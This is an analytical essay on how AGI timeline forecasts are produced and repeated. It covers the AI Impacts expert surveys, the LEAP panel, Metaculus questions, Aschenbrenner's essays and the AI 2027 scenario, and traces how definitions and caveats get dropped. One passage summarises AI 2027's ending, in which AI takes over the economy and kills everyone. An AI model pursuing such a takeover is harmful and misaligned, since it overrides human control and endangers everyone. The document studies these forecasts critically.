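| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
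| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Chance assigned people to one question or the other, so the gap of 69 years in 2023 does not come from two different kinds of researcher. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it. They list several possibilities:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
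- Before the FAOL question, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Picturing difficult jobs may have made full automation seem further away.
- Some people may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

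The journal version of the study adds a third estimate. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder.

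Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question, weights them equally, and takes the median of people's probabilities instead of the average. The result is a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. A quarter of the individual forecasts give less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter give more than 60%. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that the two questions belong together, and has very little confidence that the median is better than the average. But 2073 comes from the same survey as 2047 and is about as well supported.

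### How other writers repeated the dates

Grace (2025) reports in *FAQ*, an online answer to critics, that the 2016 survey ranked 16th among the world's most discussed papers of 2017. The survey's abstract already simplifies the forecasts. It lists activities in which researchers "predict" that AI will outperform humans, such as translating languages "by 2024" and working as a surgeon "by 2053". These are the dates for a 50% chance, but the sentence gives no probability, so a journalist could copy it accurately and still present even odds as a firm prediction. The abstract does include the 50% for HLMI, but it omits the 10% date and the assumption that science continues undisrupted.

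The abstract of the 2023 study is more careful, giving that assumption, both HLMI dates and both FAOL dates. Later writers have mostly repeated only the HLMI dates, which are earlier. Adamczewski checked 20 publications that cite the study, taken from the first two pages of Google Scholar results. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. This is a small sample of scholarly writing, but these writers presumably had access to the study, and most of those who gave a date left out the FAOL result, which makes 2047 look doubtful.

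Müller and Bostrom asked experts when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, but they loosened that definition in their conclusion. They wrote that experts expected AI to "reach overall human ability by 2040-50" and, a paragraph later, that experts thought superintelligence was "likely to come in a few decades". Walsh reported the survey more faithfully, giving the definition and all three median dates.

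Etzioni reported the poll of AI Fellows in MIT Technology Review in 2016, under the headline *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. The question Walsh quotes from the poll was about when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and someone who expects it in 40 years can still consider it a threat.

Researchers have also overlooked differences in definition when comparing surveys. Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Walsh had asked a question "almost identical" to theirs, and that the similar dates suggested their result was robust. But Walsh had used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which Grace and colleagues call less demanding elsewhere in the same paper. Walsh's experts had given a slightly later date for an easier milestone, so the two groups agreed less than the dates suggest. The mistake is easy to make because all these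 teams use the abbreviation HLMI.

The year given for the same survey also varies. In that comparison with Walsh, the 2016 survey's date is 2057, but elsewhere in the paper it is 45 years away, or 2061. Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the survey and give 2058. AI Impacts first published the 2022 result as 2059, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code. The 2016 date for FAOL is 2138 in the preprint of the 2023 study but 2136 in the text of the journal version, probably because someone added the rounded "120 years" from the 2017 abstract to 2016 instead of the exact 122. These differences matter little for a forecast this uncertain, but they make it harder to tell whether two writers are citing the same survey.

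Researchers answered the survey in October 2023, but the preprint came out in January 2024 and the journal version in October 2025. Citing the journal version as a 2025 survey makes the opinions seem two years newer than they are.

A natural short form of the result would be "Experts predict AGI by 2047." This omits the 50% probability and the 10% chance by 2027, so readers can't tell that these researchers did not rule out HLMI within four years. It also replaces HLMI with AGI. Many definitions of AGI require less than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so this makes researchers sound more cautious about AGI than they may be. Leaving out FAOL makes them sound less cautious.

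### Who answered, and can they forecast?

Critics of the AI Impacts surveys often point to the 2023 survey's 15% response rate. Grace replies that this is normal for a survey of its size. One analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results suggest a rate of only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

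A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by offering $50 for taking part, sending several reminders and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022.

Much of Grace's FAQ defends the median estimate of a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, rather than the dates. The most convincing check is that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same 5%. That check does not cover the dates, for which the evidence is mostly about demographics. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI earlier. Grace infers that a perfectly representative survey would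 have produced a somewhat earlier date.

Forecasts have differed by region throughout the series. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until HLMI, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. In 2023, the Asian group's forecast was 11 years earlier than everyone else's. A single date for "AI researchers" therefore depends partly on where the conferences' authors come from.

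Müller and Bostrom had much less evidence about the people who didn't reply. They pressed 28 of them for answers and got three, too few to show whether their views differed from those of the people who had replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire" and called the exercise a waste of time. If others declined for the same reason, the survey would have missed some of the people most likely to answer "never".

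Inviting authors from the main conferences is a good answer to Walsh's complaint about selection. A survey by the website AI Digest shows how much selection can matter. Its participants leaned toward the AI safety community, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports. Such people do not dominate the AI Impacts sample, where only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. But this also means that few of the people behind the 2047 date had thought extensively about the question.

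Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, but argue that averages of many rough guesses can still be fairly accurate and that researchers' familiarity with AI makes their guesses worth having. Averaging helps when people err in different directions, but it can't remove errors they share, such as the effects of question wording, which shift whole groups' answers by decades.

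Some of the survey's other forecasts are for much earlier dates. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecasts give AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment processing website from scratch by 2028, and at least a 50% chance of being able to fine-tune a language model without human help by then. But these are only two of the survey's 39 tasks, and success at either would be little evidence of when machines will be able to do every task.

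Grace recommends treating the dates as rough estimates and not acting on the exact numbers. The FAQ's case for running the surveys is that governments have to guess about the future of AI anyway, and that informed people's guesses are better than unstated ones. That case is reasonable, but it gives no reason to prefer 2047 to 2040, 2057 or 2073, which all come from the same replies.

### The missing 2024 results

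The 2047 date still reflects what researchers thought in October 2023. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but in May 2026 the FAQ was still the newest post on the AI Impacts blog. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel has produced more recent expert forecasts, but from different people and for a different milestone.

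## 2050 and the late 2020s: dates from forecasting panels and platforms

LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, started in June 2025 and sends its members new questions roughly once a month. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. It also has 60 superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events, and 1,400 members of the American public. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time. It combines these entries into a community forecast. In 2026, LEAP's experts produced the date 2050, while Metaculus users produced dates in 2027 and 2030. All three dates circulate as AGI forecasts, but each is for a different milestone.

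### How LEAP arrived at 2050

LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth wave of questions, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It must do so on at least 90% of each occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The definition excludes physical work but is otherwise demanding, because a system that fell short in even one non-physical occupation would not qualify.

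The panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this would happen, they then forecast the year of that vote, not the year the system would first exist. A vote gives the question a clear answer even if people still argue about AGI, but it could come years after the system exists, or before. LEAP is also planned as a three-year project, so most of the votes that the panelists were forecasting may never take place.

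The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming agreement by then, the median forecasts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

| | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
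| By 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 80% of the conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Because 62.5% is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, a straight line between them gives a median date of about 2057.

This calculation is only illustrative, because it combines the medians of two separate answers. Suppose one expert gives a 95% chance of agreement and the year 2040, another gives 80% and 2080, and a third gives 40% and 2050. The median chance is 80% and the median year is 2050, and combining these gives a 40% chance by 2050. But the second expert's chance by 2050 is below 40% and the third's is 20%, so two of the three consider it less likely. The calculation works best if the experts who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest.

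Even the institute's own summary leaves the condition out of its heading, which gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Only the text underneath explains the assumption. A footnote in the same post defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work tasks. That is harder than beating nine professionals in ten, and the footnote sets no cost limit.

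*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), a Korean blog post by Lee (2026), criticizes an investor's report for forecasting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee restates LEAP's definition accurately, including the cost limit, but the summary at the top of the post gives the median as 2050 with no condition. The still shorter form "experts expect AGI by 2050" sounds as if experts think AGI is more likely than not by then, but their answers suggest a chance of about 40%.

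The panel's superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, with a median year of 2047. AI Impacts got the same year for a different milestone in its 2023 survey of AI researchers, so "2047" can now refer to either forecast.

LEAP has since completed at least two more waves, but the institute's summaries of them, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, contain no new AGI date. The 2050 date therefore reflects opinion in spring 2026, and some evidence suggests the panel was already underestimating AI progress. In the wave that produced that date, experts also forecast the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast was 3.4 hours.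 Three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the progress that experts expected by December had therefore happened by May, although one benchmark is weak evidence about a date decades away.

### How a share of votes became a probability

In LEAP's first survey, panelists also read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute initially misreported the 23% as the chance of rapid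 progress, both in its November 2025 report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and in the online announcement.

A predicted share of votes is a different quantity from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Three panelists with very different beliefs could all have answered 23%:

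- One gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the whole panel to recognize it if it happens, and nobody to choose it otherwise.
- Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 95% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The average of these shares, weighted by their probabilities, is 9.5% + 13.5% = 23%.
- A third is certain that it won't happen but expects 23% of the panel to choose it anyway.

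The best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scored the question by squared error, which rewards giving the average. Under absolute error, the second panelist's best answer would have been 15%, the share they consider 90% likely.

Two readers objected online. One pointed out that the report had left out the words "best matching", which matter because reality could be closest to the rapid scenario without including everything in it. A co-author quickly accepted this but at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Both readers then argued that the answers were predicted vote shares, not probabilities, and by early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement. The new wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

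Ezra Karger, another author, defended asking about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast objectively. He added that even a panelist who would choose "rapid" whatever happened could usefully predict what the others would say. These are good reasons to ask about the vote, but readers still can't recover a panelist's own probability from the answer. One critic suggested asking for both. Karger also thought that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and the critic agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

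The question was three and a half pages long, mostly because of the scenarios. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it, and others probably did too, so even after the correction, the 23% may be a mixture of vote shares and probabilities.

One of the readers also objected that even the slow scenario set a high baseline, with AI able to do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots able to load a dishwasher in some modern homes. There was no option for less progress. The "slow" label might have created a framing effect by leading panelists to conclude that much faster progress was normal. The author who replied said that "best matching" also covered outcomes below the slow scenario, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. For programming, METR's result the following spring makes the baseline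 look less extreme than the critic thought. The labels could still have influenced the answers, and the published result doesn't show by how much.

The news site Aigazine reported that experts were "putting 23% odds on rapid AI progress hitting by 2030". It had accurately repeated the institute's original claim, which was mistaken. A reporter could have avoided the mistake only by finding the question in the full report. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, later made a similar complaint about another LEAP wave. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it argued that the institute's blog post on when AI would outperform superforecasters lacked the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that question, but both disputes began with the institute's own summaries of its surveys.

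### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and the easier one has the earlier date. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote the easier one for the site in January of that year. It asks for a single system that can pass several tests, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person. They include:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots
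- a score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

Under the rules given in Metaculus (2023), either a public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the system's developers can settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The official date is the day on which someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, so it could be well in the past by the time anyone agrees on it.

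The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, dates from August 2020. To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the computer. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a model Ferrari or something similar. It needs at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and it must solve 90% of the problems in the programming test APPS at the first attempt.

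Neither list closely matches what most people mean by AGI. A system could pass all the tests in the weak question and still be unable to do most jobs. A language model that could do most office work might fail the same question because the huge amount of web text it was trained on probably includes more than ten SAT exams. A system that could do every desk job but couldn't build the model car would fail the strict question, but it would meet LEAP's definition if it was cheap enough.

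It is also unclear how closely forecasters follow these lists. When one writer used the Metaculus date as a forecast of AGI, a reader objected that the criteria did not justify the term, but conceded that this depended on whether forecasters were answering the detailed criteria or the general idea in the title. If many were answering the general idea, the date would be more informative about AGI, but nobody would know which definition it was based on.

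The community's dates have moved a great deal. These are medians, and a dash means that no figure is given here for that time.

| Source and time | Weak question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, early 2025 | – | April 4, 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | May 2, 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 17, 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 23, 2028 | February 2033 |
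| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 8, 2030 |
| Metaculus, early December 2026 | – | April 15, 2030 |

The strict question's date was almost the same in December 2026 as in early 2025, but in between it had moved more than three years later and back again. The weak question's date moved nearly 14 months later between July 2025 and June 2026. Part of that delay is what happens to any forecast when time passes and the event doesn't occur.

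These medians also come with wide ranges. When the median for the weak question was September 3, 2027, the middle half of the community's forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The same range for the strict question at that time was March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus publishes these ranges beside the medians, so writers who omit them have usually seen them.

### How "weakly general" became AGI

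In July 2023 the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reposted a news article about the weak question. The article's text gave January 2026 as the date for "a weak human-like AI", about 25 years earlier than the early 2020 forecast, but the headline left out "weak". The person who reposted it added, "Im still in the 2029 camp", and predicted superintelligence five years after AGI. Within one page, the milestone had changed from a list of tests to human-like AI and then to AGI. The "2029 camp" presumably refers to Kurzweil, whose date was for a different Turing test.

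The question was still open after January 2026. It had also stayed open past October 18, 2025, which was the community's forecast when someone opened the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* One trader bet on no because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single unified system. Those are sensible reasons for a bet on this question, but they have little to do with whether AI can do people's work.

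Metaculus's own questions add to the confusion, because a writer who combined three of them could report that superintelligence would arrive before general AI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for the time between "a (weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Added to the weak question's date of September 2027, this puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the strict question's date of November 2030 for the first general AI system. Adding medians is only a rough method, and just 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 and 1,900 for the other two.

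The strict question also circulates as the date of AGI, though some retellings are more careful. A page on the Longterm Wiki describes it as Metaculus's question about "the arrival date of AGI", but also lists all four requirements. It gives the median forecast, mid-2030, and the range of the middle half of forecasts, December 2026 to March 2039. Readers can therefore see what the forecasters were predicting and decide whether to call it AGI.

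Metaculus's dates are at least 20 years earlier than LEAP's 2050, but the gap doesn't measure how much the two groups disagree, because they also forecast different milestones. Forecasting skill probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047. A fair comparison would need the same people to answer both questions.

### Pages that pool predictions

Some web pages combine thousands of "predictions" about AGI, which makes their conclusions look well supported. Two organizations alone can supply more than 7,500. The three AI Impacts surveys had 3,868 replies, and the two Metaculus questions have about 3,700 forecasters between them, many of whom have probably answered both.

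Pooling forecasts also combines dates for different milestones. The average of the AI Impacts survey's 2047, LEAP's 2050, and Metaculus's 2027 and 2030 falls between 2038 and 2039, a date that none of these groups gave for any milestone.

Shared errors also limit how much accuracy improves with more predictions. Suppose all the predictions are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging thousands of them is no more accurate than averaging ten independent predictions. With a correlation of 0.5, it is no more accurate than averaging two. People who forecast AGI read the same news, use the same AI systems and see one another's dates, so the correlation between their errors is probably well above zero.

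The Longterm Wiki shows how sources can overlap. The links recorded for one of its pages include Metaculus, a page on the timing of AGI and the singularity by the research firm AIMultiple, and two entries for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. Both 80,000 Hours entries lead to the same article, a review of other people's forecasts, so these four entries represent only three sources. The wiki's database also labels the AIMultiple page "Andrej Karpathy", the name of an AI researcher.

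That review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, keeps five types of experts separate instead of pooling their forecasts into one date, and describes them as having "different weaknesses". It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagree, and that no forecast seems especially reliable. Anyone who cites it as evidence for a particular year is therefore misusing it.

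FutureSearch, a forecasting company, avoids some of these problems by tracking named forecasters over time, which shows when each of them changed their mind. It applies one definition to all of them, the automation of most purely cognitive labor at better quality, speed and cost than people can achieve. The tracker's author admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. The author chose people who make specific predictions and revise them, which excluded most of the famous names in AI. This is a reasonable choice for studying how opinions change, but the group's average does not represent expert opinion in general.

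Forecasts from separate organizations may depend on one another. In December 2026, the key factors listed on Metaculus' strict question included a November 10 post by AI Futures Project, which wrote in the title that an "intelligence explosion" looked likely in 2027 after all. Some Metaculus forecasters had presumably read it. Anyone who counts the Metaculus date and AI Futures Project's date as two independent forecasts may therefore be counting some of the same reasoning twice.

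## 2027: dates from published scenarios

The year 2027 comes from Metaculus users and from two long online publications by former OpenAI employees. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", but he gave no probability. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an American company builds superhuman AI in 2027. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland both thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. Even so, several newspapers reported in January 2026 that the group had moved its date from 2027 to 2034.

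### Aschenbrenner's trend lines

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In his first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he took three trends from the four years before GPT-4 and extended them over the next four. Each year, AI companies were using about three times as much computing power to train their best models as the year before. Better algorithms were also cutting the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. He multiplied these two gains and called the result growth in "effective compute".

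| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times "very likely", 1,000 times "plausible" |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
| Effective compute | about 30,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 1 million times, best guess 100,000 |

The third trend, "unhobbling", covers ways of getting more out of a model, such as letting it use tools or reason step by step. Aschenbrenner didn't put a number on it but gave examples. On one set of METR's tasks, GPT-4's success rate was 5% in its raw form and 20% in the released version, and later training and better tools raised it to nearly 40%.

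Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. It argues that another jump of the same size could produce models as capable as people with PhDs. The 2027 date assumes that this jump would also take four years, the time between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023.

The trends alone aren't enough to forecast AGI in 2027, though. If computing power and efficiency each grow roughly threefold a year, effective compute grows about 10,000 times in four years, so reaching the best guess of 100,000 requires at least one of them to speed up. The trends also don't show how much effective compute AGI would take. For that, Aschenbrenner relied on the comparison to schoolchildren, although he called comparisons with human intelligence "difficult and flawed".

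Aschenbrenner acknowledged that "the error bars are large" and that progress could stall if companies ran out of training data. In an addendum, he suggested that AGI was most likely to arrive late in the decade and that people could reasonably disagree about the median. Yet he also wrote in the same chapter, "We are on course for AGI by 2027," so someone could quote him accurately and make him sound either cautious or certain. The chapter also describes AGI in two ways, as AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer and as AI that can do nearly every job people could do remotely.

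Early retellings differed in this way. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), a summary from later that June, kept the words "strikingly plausible" and the milestone of doing an AI researcher's work, and included the caveat that "none of this is set in stone". In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique for the website Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) wrote that Aschenbrenner argues AGI "will arrive", which is stronger than "strikingly plausible" but not much stronger than "on course".

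### What happens in *AI 2027*

According to the history that AI Futures Project compiled, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, and his group started its first draft in January 2024. He therefore did not get the year from Aschenbrenner's essay, which came out later. Both men had worked at OpenAI, so they had probably seen some of the same evidence.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025, but by early 2026 they are speeding up its work on algorithms by 50%. In early 2027 OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. This speeds up its research so much that superintelligence follows before the end of the year. In one of the story's two endings, AI automates the economy over the next year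 or two and then kills everyone. In the other, humanity survives.

The AI Futures Project trusted the early part of its scenario more than the rest. Its role-playing exercise based on the scenario begins in April 2027, just after a company has built a superhuman coder. According to the group's *About Us* page, the exercise starts there because it is the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

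The foreword gives a later date than the title, calling it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner had used the same phrase about AGI by 2027. The foreword also says that much of the scenario is guesswork, but gives no probability or median date.

### Two models for the superhuman coder

The forecasts behind the story are in a supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). In it, an AI counts as a superhuman coder if the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecasts assume no major catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains.

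The first model extends METR's trend in AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability. In March 2025 the best public AI model could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months, but Jurkovic's central estimate of the required length was a month and a half of work, while Lifland's was ten years.

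They were also unsure about the shape of the trend. Each gave a 40% to 45% chance that every doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. A simplified calculation, using 2,000 working hours a year, shows how much this matters.

| | Until tasks of 1.5 months (10 doublings) | Until tasks of 10 years (about 16 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
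| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The full model then added some months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. It also subtracted some time because AI would help with the research and because companies have better models internally than they release.

The second model, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to progress from tidy test problems to real work, such as handling huge codebases or doing tasks without clear feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic preferred this model. FutureSearch, whose forecasters contributed to the supplement, also used it to make estimates.

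| Median date for a superhuman coder | Time-horizon model | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall judgment | 80% range of overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Every forecaster's overall median was later than the date in the story. Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* explains why FutureSearch expected superhuman coding later than the other forecasters did. The supplement says that 2027 was one of the most likely single years in every version of the models. This is compatible with the later medians, but it is a much weaker claim than a median of 2027.

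### Why the title says 2027

Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, still had a median of 2027 in January 2025. He moved it to 2028 in February, two months before publication, mainly because he found the benchmarks-and-gaps argument in the supporting research convincing. The authors say they kept 2027 in the title because rewriting a nearly finished draft around 2028 would have been too much work.

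The scenario had followed Kokotajlo's opinion from the beginning. Lifland's median for AGI was 2038 when drafting began and 2031 at publication.

The authors defend the title by saying that, at publication, most of them thought the most likely single year was 2027 or 2028. One reader still found the choice "a bit disingenuous" and would have set the story in 2029 or 2030. One author replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles was fine, as long as they were open about it. That rule is sensible because a scenario has to be set in some year, but readers can't apply it without knowing the percentiles, which the foreword didn't give.

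Another reader raised a mathematical problem with the method used to write *AI 2027*, which was to start in the present and repeatedly ask what would happen next. Suppose a story has five independent steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking 3 months and a 40% chance of taking 12. If every step takes its most likely time, the story lasts 15 months, but the chance of all five going that quickly is only about 8%. The most likely outcome is that two steps are slow, which makes the total 33 months. A story made of the most likely next steps can therefore end well before the most likely date. This doesn't prove that *AI 2027* is too fast, because its authors discarded several drafts and also had their models to guide them. But it is a reason not to treat the date at the end of such a story as the date its authors think most likely.

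### A physicist's criticism of the models

AI 2027 offered $100 to anyone who found an error in it and at least $250 to anyone who changed its authors' minds about an important forecast. In mid-2025 a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym published a long criticism of its timelines models and their code.

Criticism focused mainly on the accelerating version of the time-horizon trend. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, regardless of its starting length or the length a superhuman coder needs. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The code also fixed the 10% at a single value,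 although few numbers in the model affected the result more.

The physicist then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, and both matched the 11 measurements about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of only a few months for that year. The past data therefore couldn't show which curve to use.

The presentation also had problems. The forecasters had shared a graph as their prediction, but it did not come from either model. The supplement described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. The physicist also ran the time-horizon model backward and found that it implied help from AI had made AI progress about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of that help was only 3% to 30%.

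The authors accepted much of this. They apologized for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and agreed that the model might be better without RE-Bench. They still thought estimating a maximum RE-Bench score was better than fitting no curve. Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025 after earlier feedback, which moved his medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. In December the authors disclosed a coding error that had made one model's median about nine months too early. They also added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

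The criticism shows that the models were weak evidence for 2027 in particular, because their result depended heavily on an assumption the data could not test. It does not show that the assumption was wrong. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, steady doubling would give a time horizon of about 2 hours and 10 minutes in May 2026, and the accelerating trend would give about 2 hours and 55 minutes. METR's result for Mythos that month was 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly above even the faster curve. But METR had revised its measurements in the meantime, and a single model can easily be above or below a trend.

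### "Around 2030"

People soon repeated the year in the title of *AI 2027* without its qualifications. On April 4, 2025, the day after it came out, a Chinese headline said superintelligence would take over the world in 2027. Meanwhile, its authors were moving their dates later. These are their medians for AGI, in the strict sense of AI that at least matches top human experts.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
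|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July or August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected to the title. Marcus had reviewed the scenario before publication, according to its acknowledgments.

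The objection is partly fair. Far more people see a title than a supplement, and the group chose a title that most of its forecasters' medians already contradicted. But anyone who took the title as the old forecast would conclude that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by three years in seven months, when it had moved by about two. The introduction to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland about *AI 2027*, mentions a newer project by the group, *AI 2040*, which also has a year in its title.

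By then people were also repeating the year without naming any forecaster. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, an investor's outlook, says that "AGI in 2027" came up often in Silicon Valley conversations and that people have gradually backed away from that date since June 2025. It is hard to know how much of that talk came from the two scenarios, because company leaders were also predicting AGI within a few years.

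### The reported delay to 2034

At the end of December 2025, AI Futures Project published its AI Futures Model, which replaced its two earlier models. In January 2026, the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and other outlets reported the new model as a delay to 2034. The group replied with a list of errors in the coverage.

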